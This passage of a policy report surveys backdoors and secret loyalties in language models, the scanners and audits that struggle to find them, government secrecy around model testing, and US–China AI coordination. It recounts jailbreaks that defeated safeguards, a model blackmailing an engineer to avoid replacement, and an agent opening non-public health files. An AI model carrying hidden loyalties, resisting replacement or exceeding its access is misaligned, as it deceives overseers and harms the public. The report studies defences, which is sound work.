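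Auditors who could only talk to the models did badly. Lamerton and Roger tried five methods, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer for it. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Best result for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
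| The circumstances that activate the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it serves, but not the circumstances | 17% |

An automated auditing program, which holds longer conversations, also failed to distinguish the trained models from ordinary ones unless it was given both the politician and the circumstances. Even then, the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in many conversations, so an auditor could easily flag an untrained model by mistake.

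An auditor could test every plausible politician in every plausible situation. With 100 politicians, 100 situations and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the right combination might still not be on the list.

These failures may reflect how rarely the loyalty appeared rather than any skill at hiding it. The three diluted models showed it in only 3 of 300 conversations with the auditing program, which suggests that it seldom came up in conversations unlike those in training. A loyalty this narrow is hard to find but also of little use to the politician. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

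### Searching for hidden triggers

Inspectors who have a model's weights can scan it for backdoors as well as ask it questions. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published such a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, looks for suspicious phrases among them, and tests those phrases in prompts. A real trigger tends to capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its answer much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

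The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. A company that checks thousands of downloaded models would need a much lower rate. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. This behaviour is less predictable than a fixed response, and a spy would be more likely to want it. Microsoft says the scanner cannot inspect models available only through a developer's servers, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

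The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using a backdoor that responded to a type of conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 texts they extracted from the model was related to the backdoor.

Their own method compares the suspect model with one they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. These should include prompts that contain the trigger or concern related subjects, because the clean model never learned the hidden behaviour.

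The researchers tested the method on four backdoors of their own in a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored how well its ten most suspicious groups of prompts matched each backdoor, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.02. A backdoor for obsessive Harry Potter fans scored 0.74. The lowest score, 0.32, was for a backdoor that gave politically slanted answers only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked about policy. This backdoor is much closer to what a foreign intelligence service might want. The method still did far better than chance, but it gives a person a list of prompts to investigate and cannot certify that a model has no backdoors.

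Finding a trigger also doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a French study, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found that some patterns inside the models identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing other patterns did stop the switch.

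### What has happened outside the laboratory

The clearest public case of a backdoor from web text seems to have been an accident. xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, where a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posts jailbreaks. Banerjee writes that typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove Grok's safeguards, and that there was no evidence that Pliny intended this. Grok 4 is far larger than the models in the laboratory studies and had been through post-training, so the case suggests that poisoned public text can affect a commercial product. However, Pliny's jailbreaks were widespread on X, so an attacker might need far more than 250 documents to repeat the result.

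Banerjee and Aarne also report a deliberate case, in which Pliny planted text in public code repositories and later used it to get past DeepSeek R1's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if the account is accurate, one person did this without a government's help.

Kwon and colleagues mention a frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches reports from July 2025 that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should check its maker's views, and the company changed the model's instructions. If so, this was not a secret loyalty, because Kwon and colleagues use the term only for loyalties that someone created intentionally. In May 2025, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in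 unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. That was tampering by someone with access, but so clumsy that users noticed within hours.

The insecure code that CrowdStrike got from R1 looks more like a state backdoor than any of these incidents do, but the model's behaviour alone cannot prove that anyone intended it.

### Would a state think it worth the trouble?

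Descriptions of states tampering with frontier models are still conjecture. Banerjee imagines Chinese intelligence poisoning an American programming agent in 2028 so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software. He doubts his own scenario, because a backdoor that responds to all American code would probably show up in testing before release. One that responds to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect only software containing the phrase. A state could plant the phrase in software it had broken into, but it would then already have some access to its target.

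A foreign attacker also knows little about how the developer trains its models. It cannot see the developer's data filters or test the attack on the real system, and it may wait months to learn whether the poisoned data worked. Recruiting an employee would solve some of these problems, but that person might confess or get caught. Exposure could bring sanctions, retaliation and a search for other tampering. Hijacking an AI agent or exploiting an ordinary software flaw often takes fewer resources and gives a result sooner.

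The Crypto AG case weakens the argument that insiders would expose tampering. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines, and Bühler spoke publicly about his suspicions after his release. Several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Customers can apparently ignore suspicions if nobody has proof. A frontier model may be harder to rig secretly than a cipher machine, because many more people train, test and attack it.

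Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, though it isn't evidence that there have been any. The experiments and states' record of sabotage elsewhere justify precautions, but they can't be used to estimate how many models states have already altered.

A developer's home government can ask it to change a model instead of breaking into its systems. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among the possible insiders because executives can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. The main deterrent would be commercial, since foreign customers might leave a developer caught hiding a change for its government.

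### Defences at each stage

| Stage | Main defences | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Filters; records of where each text came from | Poison that looks harmless |
| Training | Approval by several people for changes to data; logs that nobody can edit | A conspiracy of insiders, or an executive who can override the rules |
| Storing and installing the model | Digital fingerprints that reveal whether anyone has replaced the weights | Tampering that happened during training |
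| Testing the finished model | Behavioural tests; scanners; inspection of the weights | Narrow or unfamiliar triggers |
| Use | Monitoring; limited permissions; isolated environments | Harm that looks like an ordinary mistake |

Filters must be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must plant 250,000. That is a lot for one person, but Russia's Pravda network publishes more than ten times as many articles in a year. A filter strict enough to catch all the poisoned text might also remove enough good text to make the model worse.

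Some poisoned training data is hard for a filter to detect. Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though this works only if both models start from the same base model. In another experiment, Phantom Transfer, an AI filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. These attacks mostly threaten post-training and the artificial data that developers increasingly use, rather than ordinary web pages.

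Lamerton and Roger's poisoned data was easier to spot. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of danger. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the dataset with 12.5% poisoned data, 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. The last result is weak, because three conversations picked at random would include a poisoned one about 9% of the time. It could still be worth a developer's time to investigate three flagged conversations if one of them revealed an attack.

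Banerjee suggests that a developer could also run all its training data through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the trigger was in the data, this might reveal both the trigger and its effect. It would be expensive, and it works only if the developer has kept an untouched copy of the data. A cheaper method is to compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the approved weights, and check regularly that the weights on the developer's servers still produce the same code. This would expose an intruder who had swapped in a poisoned version. The method can't be used until training ends, because the weights change constantly before then.

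None of these defences can prove that a model hasn't been tampered with, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a tampered model could do. A customer can restrict an agent's access, run it in an isolated environment and have a person review sensitive actions. A government can also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, which would help unless all the models had been trained on the same poisoned data.

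Most of these measures depend on the developer wanting to find the tampering. If its own government has asked for the change and its chief executive has agreed, the company's filters and scanners will not stop it. Requiring several people to approve each change helps more in that case, because the executive would have to persuade or deceive them, and any of them could refuse or tell someone outside the company.

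## What does secrecy do to outside checks on models?

Secrecy can weaken every check that depends on outsiders, from academic tests to lawsuits. An employee who discovers a secret change to a model can warn people outside the company, but doing so may be a crime if the government has classified the information. Governments still have good reasons to hide some facts about models.

### What is worth hiding

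The case for secrecy is clearest for the weights, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can then remove its refusals. Detailed descriptions of weaknesses also help attackers. For example, FAR.AI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards with a jailbreak already published for an older model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that criminals could also use a published test of hacking ability to improve their own systems.

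Secret test questions can also make results more accurate, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI keeps the questions in its PortBench programming test private but has published models' scores.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, made a similar compromise. In spring 2026 it secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got around each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours and assembled largely workable plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO published this finding in November but withheld the prompts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced each plan. GAO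 was able to warn Congress without giving terrorists instructions, but readers can't tell how much of each plan came from the chatbot, since the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience.

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems. Replacing encryption can take years, so naming the systems might have helped attackers long before most users could respond. But a bank can't tell from the statement whether its systems are at risk, and outsiders can't check the agencies' conclusion that there is no immediate and widespread threat.

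### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump made secrecy part of the government's testing of frontier models in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model exceeds the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

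Under Trump's AI executive order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. The order does not require developers to take part or to get a licence. A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* sees no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing a company to submit a model. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, so a developer thinking of refusing a review knows the government has other ways to restrict its models.

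In August the White House said it had finished the detailed framework but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the government need not broadcast a document to everyone just because it is unclassified. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the government would have to store the models securely and log who used them. The framework covers only closed models, not open-weight ones, which nobody can recall after release.

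The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

| Part of the review | Who may see it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and threshold | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Nothing, because they are classified |
| Results for a model | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No right to see them |
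| Framework | Officials and invited companies | Leaks |
| List of participants | Officials | No official list |
| Choice of trusted partners | Officials and the developer | No published criteria |

A developer can still publish its own test results, but it could not lawfully quote a classified assessment. The order does not require officials to report a dangerous result to Congress or to customers.

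### What outsiders lose

In May, the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

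CAISI and its British counterpart still published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so the pause wasn't total. But by November the centre, renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said its leaders had also been told to report informally to a White House office. This might bring the centre more money and attention, or make it easier for the White House to soften unwelcome findings. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

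Without published methods, other researchers can't repeat a test or find its mistakes. Two Microsoft researchers could spot the possible backdoor in Dual_EC, a random number generator the NSA had supported, because NIST had published the design. Nobody outside the government and the companies it chooses can examine the NSA's new tests this way. Publishing can also help the US in its rivalry with China. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, partly because its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that China has more reason to race if it can't see what American AI models can do.

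Secrecy may also keep a warning from others who use the same technology. Before Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities hid the causes of the Leningrad accident from people running reactors of the same type. In June 2026 the US government did not publish the jailbreak finding that led it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Withholding the prompt itself was sensible, but other developers needed to know whether it also worked on their models.

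Five U.S. senators (2026) complained in August that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated out of public view for 18 days before the department lifted its restrictions. They asked whether outside experts could take part in testing and how the government records any model changes it requests, "formally or informally". If an official asks for a change by phone and nobody writes it down, later investigators may have no way to discover the government's role.

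Legislators rely on test results to decide what to fund. In 1986 Congress made the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for live-fire tests, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. In 2026 the office took its reports off the public internet. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That is plausible for new reports, but foreign governments have had years to copy the old ones. The law still requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

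Secrecy can also keep evidence from courts. Judge Lin could reject the Pentagon's reasons for punishing Anthropic because she could compare them with what officials had written at the time. In other cases the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. The Supreme Court confirmed this power in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. The widows had asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said it could reveal secret equipment. The report, released decades later, described poor maintenance and said very little about the equipment. A federal appeals court later declined to find that the Air Force had committed fraud, but withholding the report had deprived the widows of their best evidence of negligence.

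### Models that only governments can use

For a public model, the main source of information is usually the system card, a document describing the developer's tests and their results. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported in it, for example, that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being replaced. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced the Claude Gov models in a short post. It said these models had gone through the same safety testing but gave no test results.

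The public later learned much more about Claude Gov from Anthropic's lawsuits, but other suppliers have not had to reveal as much. In spring 2026 the Pentagon said it had reached agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Outsiders can't check how any of these systems behave.

A public system card gives only partial information about a model's government version. If both versions use the same weights, tests of what the model can do should apply to both, but tests of the public version's filters may not. If the developer has retrained the model for the government, its refusals may also differ, as Claude Gov's do.

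Developers also give CAISI models with fewer safeguards, so that testers can measure what the models could do if the safeguards failed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that some of this testing takes place in classified facilities. Because developers supply these models for testing, the government's possession of them is not evidence of misuse, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials use them only for tests.

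### Twelve weeks without a warning

Companies can delay warnings without government involvement. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

More than half of that time passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, which suggests that its monitoring failed, not that it chose to keep quiet. OpenAI then knew for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. A company may need some of that time to work out what its agent did. It also has commercial reasons to wait, because an admission can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. During the delay, Australian officials could not investigate the access, repair the weakness or decide whether to warn anyone.

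Nothing on the public record suggests that geopolitics contributed to the delay. No government is known to have asked OpenAI to stay silent, and no secrecy law is known to have prevented it from telling Australia sooner. That makes the case a useful comparison, because an ordinary company delayed in a way that people might expect of a classified programme.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Trump's new AI task force is due to consider whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. With such a duty, Washington would learn of incidents sooner, but this would help Australia only if American officials passed the warning on. If they classified the incident, Australia might wait longer than it did in 2026.

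### Who would look for the government's own influence?

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, see a conflict of interest in leaving these tests to the executive branch. Its agencies have good reason to search a model for loyalty to China or to the developer, but much less reason to search for loyalty to the president or their own leaders. They also have power over developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition law. A company might bias a model without being ordered to if it expected this to win a contract or speed up approval.

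To show that the temptation isn't limited to one party, Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. A federal appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

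There is no public evidence that any American model has a secret loyalty to the executive branch. A new president would also have strong reason to check models for loyalty to the previous one. But that check might come years late and would work only if someone had kept the old models and records. NSPM-11 doesn't solve the problem either, because it restricts only changes that the government has not approved.

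Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. Until that team exists, they want independent researchers to test public models, because congressional staff mostly use the same ones. They expect this testing to deter officials from asking a company for a hidden objective, since the company could reply that testers would discover it. The experiments so far don't support that expectation. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed when they could only talk to the models. Dillingham and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. Without the same access, including to models on classified networks, a congressional team could probably find only obvious bias.

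The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It recommends that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess and already have secure facilities. But they depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be better placed to correct a technical mistake than to accuse the executive branch of planting a bias.

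### What China discloses

Chinese regulators openly test chatbots for a kind of loyalty to the state by checking whether their political answers are acceptable. They disclose more than the NSA in one respect, because the standard that sets the required refusal rates is public, while the American threshold is classified. The internet regulator also publishes lists of registered services, but not the security assessments behind them. Outsiders can therefore learn that a chatbot passed, but not which questions it answered badly.

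SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers publish few safety results. Tencent's report on Hy4 is an exception. Until 2026, CAISI provided some of the missing information about political content. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to do so "as appropriate" under Trump's own action plan. Academic researchers can still test these models, but usually with less money and no official access.

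China also restricts warnings about flaws in ordinary software. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and the rules generally forbid anyone to publish the details before a fix is ready. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used around the world, to the volunteers who maintain it. They released a fix in December. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

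## What could let states compete without weakening their models?

States are unlikely to stop competing over AI, so the practical aim is to keep competition from leading to shorter tests or hidden faults. In the autumn of 2026, companies and governments began trying several ways to do this. A country can adopt some of them on its own, while others require the United States and China to agree.

### Evaluators inside the company

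In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing AI development. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside testers have usually had a short time with a nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, read the records of earlier incidents and ask staff why they had dropped a test. That would make it harder for a company in a hurry to cut testing without anyone outside knowing.

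The American nuclear industry has a stricter version of this arrangement. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants, and it rotates them so they don't grow too close to the staff. These inspectors work for an agency that can shut a reactor down, whereas an evaluator at an AI company is there with the company's consent and may need its permission to publish anything. Even METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported on its security in October.

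Pressure from the company's own government is harder to deal with. If a defence ministry asked for a secret change to a classified model, an evaluator without a security clearance would not see it, and one with a clearance could go to prison for revealing it. Embedded evaluators would help in that case only if the law let them report to someone outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee.

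### Audits required by law

An Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits starting in 2028, so a company cannot drop them when a competitor gets close. That is a long wait when the leading models change every few months. Congress could also override the requirement before it takes effect, as the original FRONTIER Act might have done.

An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors lack the detailed, agreed standards that accountants have. If an audit only checks whether a developer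 followed its own safety policy, a developer with a weak policy can pass easily.

Audits may also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million audit takes 5% of annual revenue from a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion, so a large developer might welcome a rule that keeps newcomers out. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California does by applying the strictest duties in its frontier AI act only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially by distilling a larger one, so every exemption leaves some risk uncovered. Where the danger is serious, public funding for testing would be better, because it lowers the cost for small companies without exempting them.

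### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI). They promised to adopt four layers of safety controls and audits, but there are no penalties for breaking the promise. The Accord could ease competitive pressure among leading American developers, because if they all pay for the same checks, none of them falls behind the others by doing so.

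The signatories have since accepted deadlines, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, which cites Reuters. By 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls on its models, including some to stop them from getting into digital systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of its board must have met to review compliance. The deadlines do not settle whether the auditor may publish its findings, which matters more than whether the public can confirm that a company hired an auditor, something anyone can do if the company names it.

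The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it, at best, to make development safer, with companies offsetting part of the benefit by going faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. Because they race harder in response, it falls only to 66%.

This calculation does not measure the Accord. Gan's conclusion also depends on companies being free to set their own pace. An auditor who could hold back a model until the developer fixed it would slow the company somewhat, but a voluntary agreement is unlikely to grant that power.

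Amodei's second step, an agreement between companies on the pace of development, would address speed directly, but in Gan's model such a voluntary promise does not last because each company would profit by breaking it. The agreement might also be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from jointly restricting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the possibility of a lawsuit alone may deter companies from working together on safety. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines explaining which collaborations they would accept.

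Some companies have cooperated anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share safety information, although Felstead notes that few details are public. Clearer legal protection for joint tests and incident reports would remove an obstacle with little harm to competition. Protecting agreements to slow down is much riskier. Companies allowed to delay products together could use the same arrangement to keep prices up, so a public authority would need to set the limits and check who benefits.

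Gan also describes a way to slow the race without limiting how fast anyone can work. If every company published its capability advances immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold their best ideas. Foreign competitors would also read the results, so a government that wants to preserve a lead over China is unlikely to support this.

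### Buying tested models

Governments can also change what they reward when they buy AI. Hegseth's 30-day criterion favours speed. A ministry could instead give credit for independent test results and pay for the testing time, so that a careful supplier does not lose the contract to a faster one. This would relieve the financial pressure. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, in which the customer insists on certification, is an encouraging precedent.

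A supplier also needs a reason to admit faults, because it has an incentive to hide them if the customer cancels the contract whenever it learns of one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a $200 million contract finds a fault in its model, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover it. Reporting the fault would cost the company $200 million, while silence would cost it $40 million on average. If the customer instead promises not to cancel over faults the company reports promptly, and the repair costs $10 million, reporting costs less than silence.

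The United States has made a similar promise to pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. They can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. It makes exceptions for crimes and accidents. An AI version would need exceptions too, because otherwise a supplier could report a fault it had known about for a year and escape the consequences.

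The Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic for admitting that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, but its treatment of the company might still lead another supplier to say less about its own model's limits. A procurement rule protecting suppliers that admit such limits would offer little protection if the defense secretary could later label the same supplier a supply-chain risk. A statute that courts could enforce would protect them better.

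Developers may train their models specifically for the tests used in purchasing, so ministries would have to keep some questions private and change them often. Ministries would also have to resist waiving the tests for systems they badly wanted.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Even with these domestic measures, governments could still misunderstand each other. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that in late September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their officials had held the first AI dialogue earlier that month, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*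 (2026).

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that the two sides had confirmed their next exchange for 27 November. Apparently neither government had published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced. Before the planned date, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Gilad Abiri, in an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, also wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

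Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would relieve the pressure on each military to hand decisions to machines to act faster than the other. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for AI to stay under human control. In 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

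The Shenzhen understanding is hard to check. From outside, a strike that an officer approved after a minute's thought looks the same as one that a machine ordered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

The incident channel has more practical gaps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests having technical staff run the channel. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government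 also can't share news of an incident it doesn't know about, and the company involved may not know either. OpenAI took weeks to learn that its agent had opened files at Australia's Medicare.

The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. A government could also misuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. Even an honest warning may reveal a weakness that the other side can exploit. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that disclosing a failure hurts whoever does it, while everyone shares the benefit. They think narrow cooperation is still worthwhile, since it does not require either country to trust the other, share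 its best models or slow down.

The Cold War offers some support for this view. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. The United States could share the idea without revealing the detailed designs. The arms race continued, and it is unclear how much the Soviet Union learned from this, since it developed its own controls in secret.

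Governments could share some AI safety methods in the same way. A technique for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers makes a rival's model safer without making it much more capable. A test of hacking ability is riskier to share, because the other side could use it to train a model that is better at hacking. The two governments could start with methods that improve safety without adding much capability, though researchers may disagree about whether some methods qualify.

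### Limits on training

A limit on the size or speed of training runs would go further, because it would address the fear that a rival will arrive first. Governments have tried to ban a dangerous technology without inspections before, in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons but has no system for inspecting laboratories. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly building up the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

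In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty for well over a decade without anyone being able to prove it.

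A data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, just as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But inspectors have an advantage with AI training, because it needs very large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make.

| What an inspector wants to know | Possible method | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite pictures, power supplies, building permits | Mostly |
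| How many advanced chips a country has | Sales records and factory inspections | Partly, because of smuggling and domestic production |
| Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Timing its replies to trusted servers | Yes, if the owner cooperates and nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Whether chips are training a forbidden model | Protected logs, with inspectors repeating parts of the training | Not yet at full scale between rivals |
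| Whether a developer has found a way to train with far fewer chips | Access to code and staff | Not reliably |

Timing works because a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's request, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This limits how far away the chip can be but does not show what it is computing or who is renting it.

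In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what AI chips had been used for. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would choose some chips, repeat small parts of the recorded training and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A hidden training run would leave fingerprints that matched no record. If a developer had used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so this check would miss a secret data centre. Developers would also worry that foreign inspectors might steal their weights or methods.

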